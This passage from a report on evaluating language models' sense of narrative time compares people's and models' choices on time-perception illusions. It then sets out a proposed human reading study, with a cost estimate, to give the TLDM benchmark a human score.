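For the last illusion, research predicts the opposite answer when the question is about reading time. A busy passage should seem to take longer to read than an empty one, because intervals of a few seconds feel longer when more happens in them.

Sixty people answered 25 questions each, and their choices matched the predictions in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and point of view. The effects were often modest. When people judged how the evening felt to the character, they chose the empty evening 70% of the time. The figure for the oddball illusion was 61%, which was no longer statistically significant after Bao and Srikumar controlled for differences in the passages' wording. In the other three combinations, there may be no effect, or there may have been too few answers to detect one, since each pair of passages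 received only about five answers for each point of view.

Wherever people showed an effect, the 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed one in the same direction, and it was usually stronger. For the empty evening, the models made the predicted choice 84% of the time. Across all the illusions, they made the predicted choice 17 percentage points more often than people did (95% confidence interval 12 to 21).

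Both events last the same time, so neither answer is correct, and choosing the predicted answer more often does not make the models better at this task. If 61% of people say that one event felt longer and a model chooses that event every time, the model matches the majority view but does not reproduce the disagreement. The comparison is also uneven because people had to answer quickly from intuition, while some of the models reasoned first.

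The models may have learned the typical answer from their training data, including research on these illusions. Bao and Srikumar found that Qwen3-32B referred to psychology in 38.6% of its written reasoning on the main set of questions. But it made the predicted choice about equally often with such references (80.7%) and without them (81.7%), so the references are unlikely to explain the difference between models and people.

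The study cannot show how accurately anyone would estimate how much time passes in a novel, because nobody had to give a figure in hours or years or read more than two short passages at a time. Its results do give testers a reason to ask separately how much time passes and how long it feels. They are also a reason not to replace human readers with models to save money, because models that exaggerate a typical human response would make people seem more alike than they are.

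### A human score for TLDM

Researchers cannot simply give the TLDM tasks to people and compare the results, because the reference answers depend on reading each chapter without the others, and a person who has read chapter one cannot forget it before reading chapter two. Underwood makes the same point about rewording a question slightly and asking it again, which works with a model but not with someone who remembers their first answer.

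Using a different person for each chapter would avoid this, but the forty texts would require about 1,080 readers. Their combined answers would also reflect many people's ways of describing a place, while a model's answers come from one source. Any human comparison also brings back the cost that Hamilton and colleagues set out to avoid.

A smaller study could still supply a useful human score. It could use nine complete TLDM novels, three each of about 20,000, 40,000 and 100,000 words, with ten readers per novel who regularly read fiction but have not read that book. Two other people would annotate each novel with the book open, first separately, and then agree on reference answers.

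After finishing the book, readers would do four tasks from memory:

- summarise the plot in a fixed number of words
- give the last location of each character on a list of names and short descriptions
- estimate ten intervals in the story, such as the time between Clara's meeting with the sailor and the fire, and put ten pairs of events in order
- answer ten questions about causes and characters' goals, which TLDM does not test directly

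After answering from memory, the readers would get the book back and have an hour to correct their answers, so each reader would have a closed-book and an open-book score. Models would do the same tasks with the text in their context windows, and the tester would compare their scores mainly with the readers' open-book scores. To match reading from memory more closely, a model could receive one chapter at a time, keep notes of limited length and answer from the notes alone.

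The study by Schwabe and colleagues is a good starting point for the tasks, because it used a novel with flashbacks and tested readers on the order of events in both the text and the story. A tester would have to let people read outside the laboratory, since nobody can read 100,000 words in one visit. An e-reader that records page turns could show whether they finished the book. The report should include the scores of everyone who finished, even those who scored badly.

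Reading all nine novels once takes about 43 hours at 186 words a minute. The other figures in the table are based on the assumptions that each reader spends two hours on tasks and that annotating a book takes as long as reading it.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ten readers for each novel | 430 |
| Tasks for the 90 readers | 180 |
| Two annotators reading each novel | 86 |
| Preparing reference answers | 86 |
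| Total | 782 |

At $20 an hour, this would cost about $15,600, slightly less than it cost to check the answers for OAKS-N. Nine novels are too few for firm conclusions about length, but people and models would at least have read the same books.

A tester could also use TLDM's scoring code to compare the lists of locations that the two annotators first made separately, and then score each model's list against both. If the annotators scored only 0.30 against each other, a model that scored 0.25 against them would be almost as close to each annotator as they were to one another, and most of its apparent failure would come from the scoring rule. If the annotators scored 0.80, the rule could not explain a model's 0.25.
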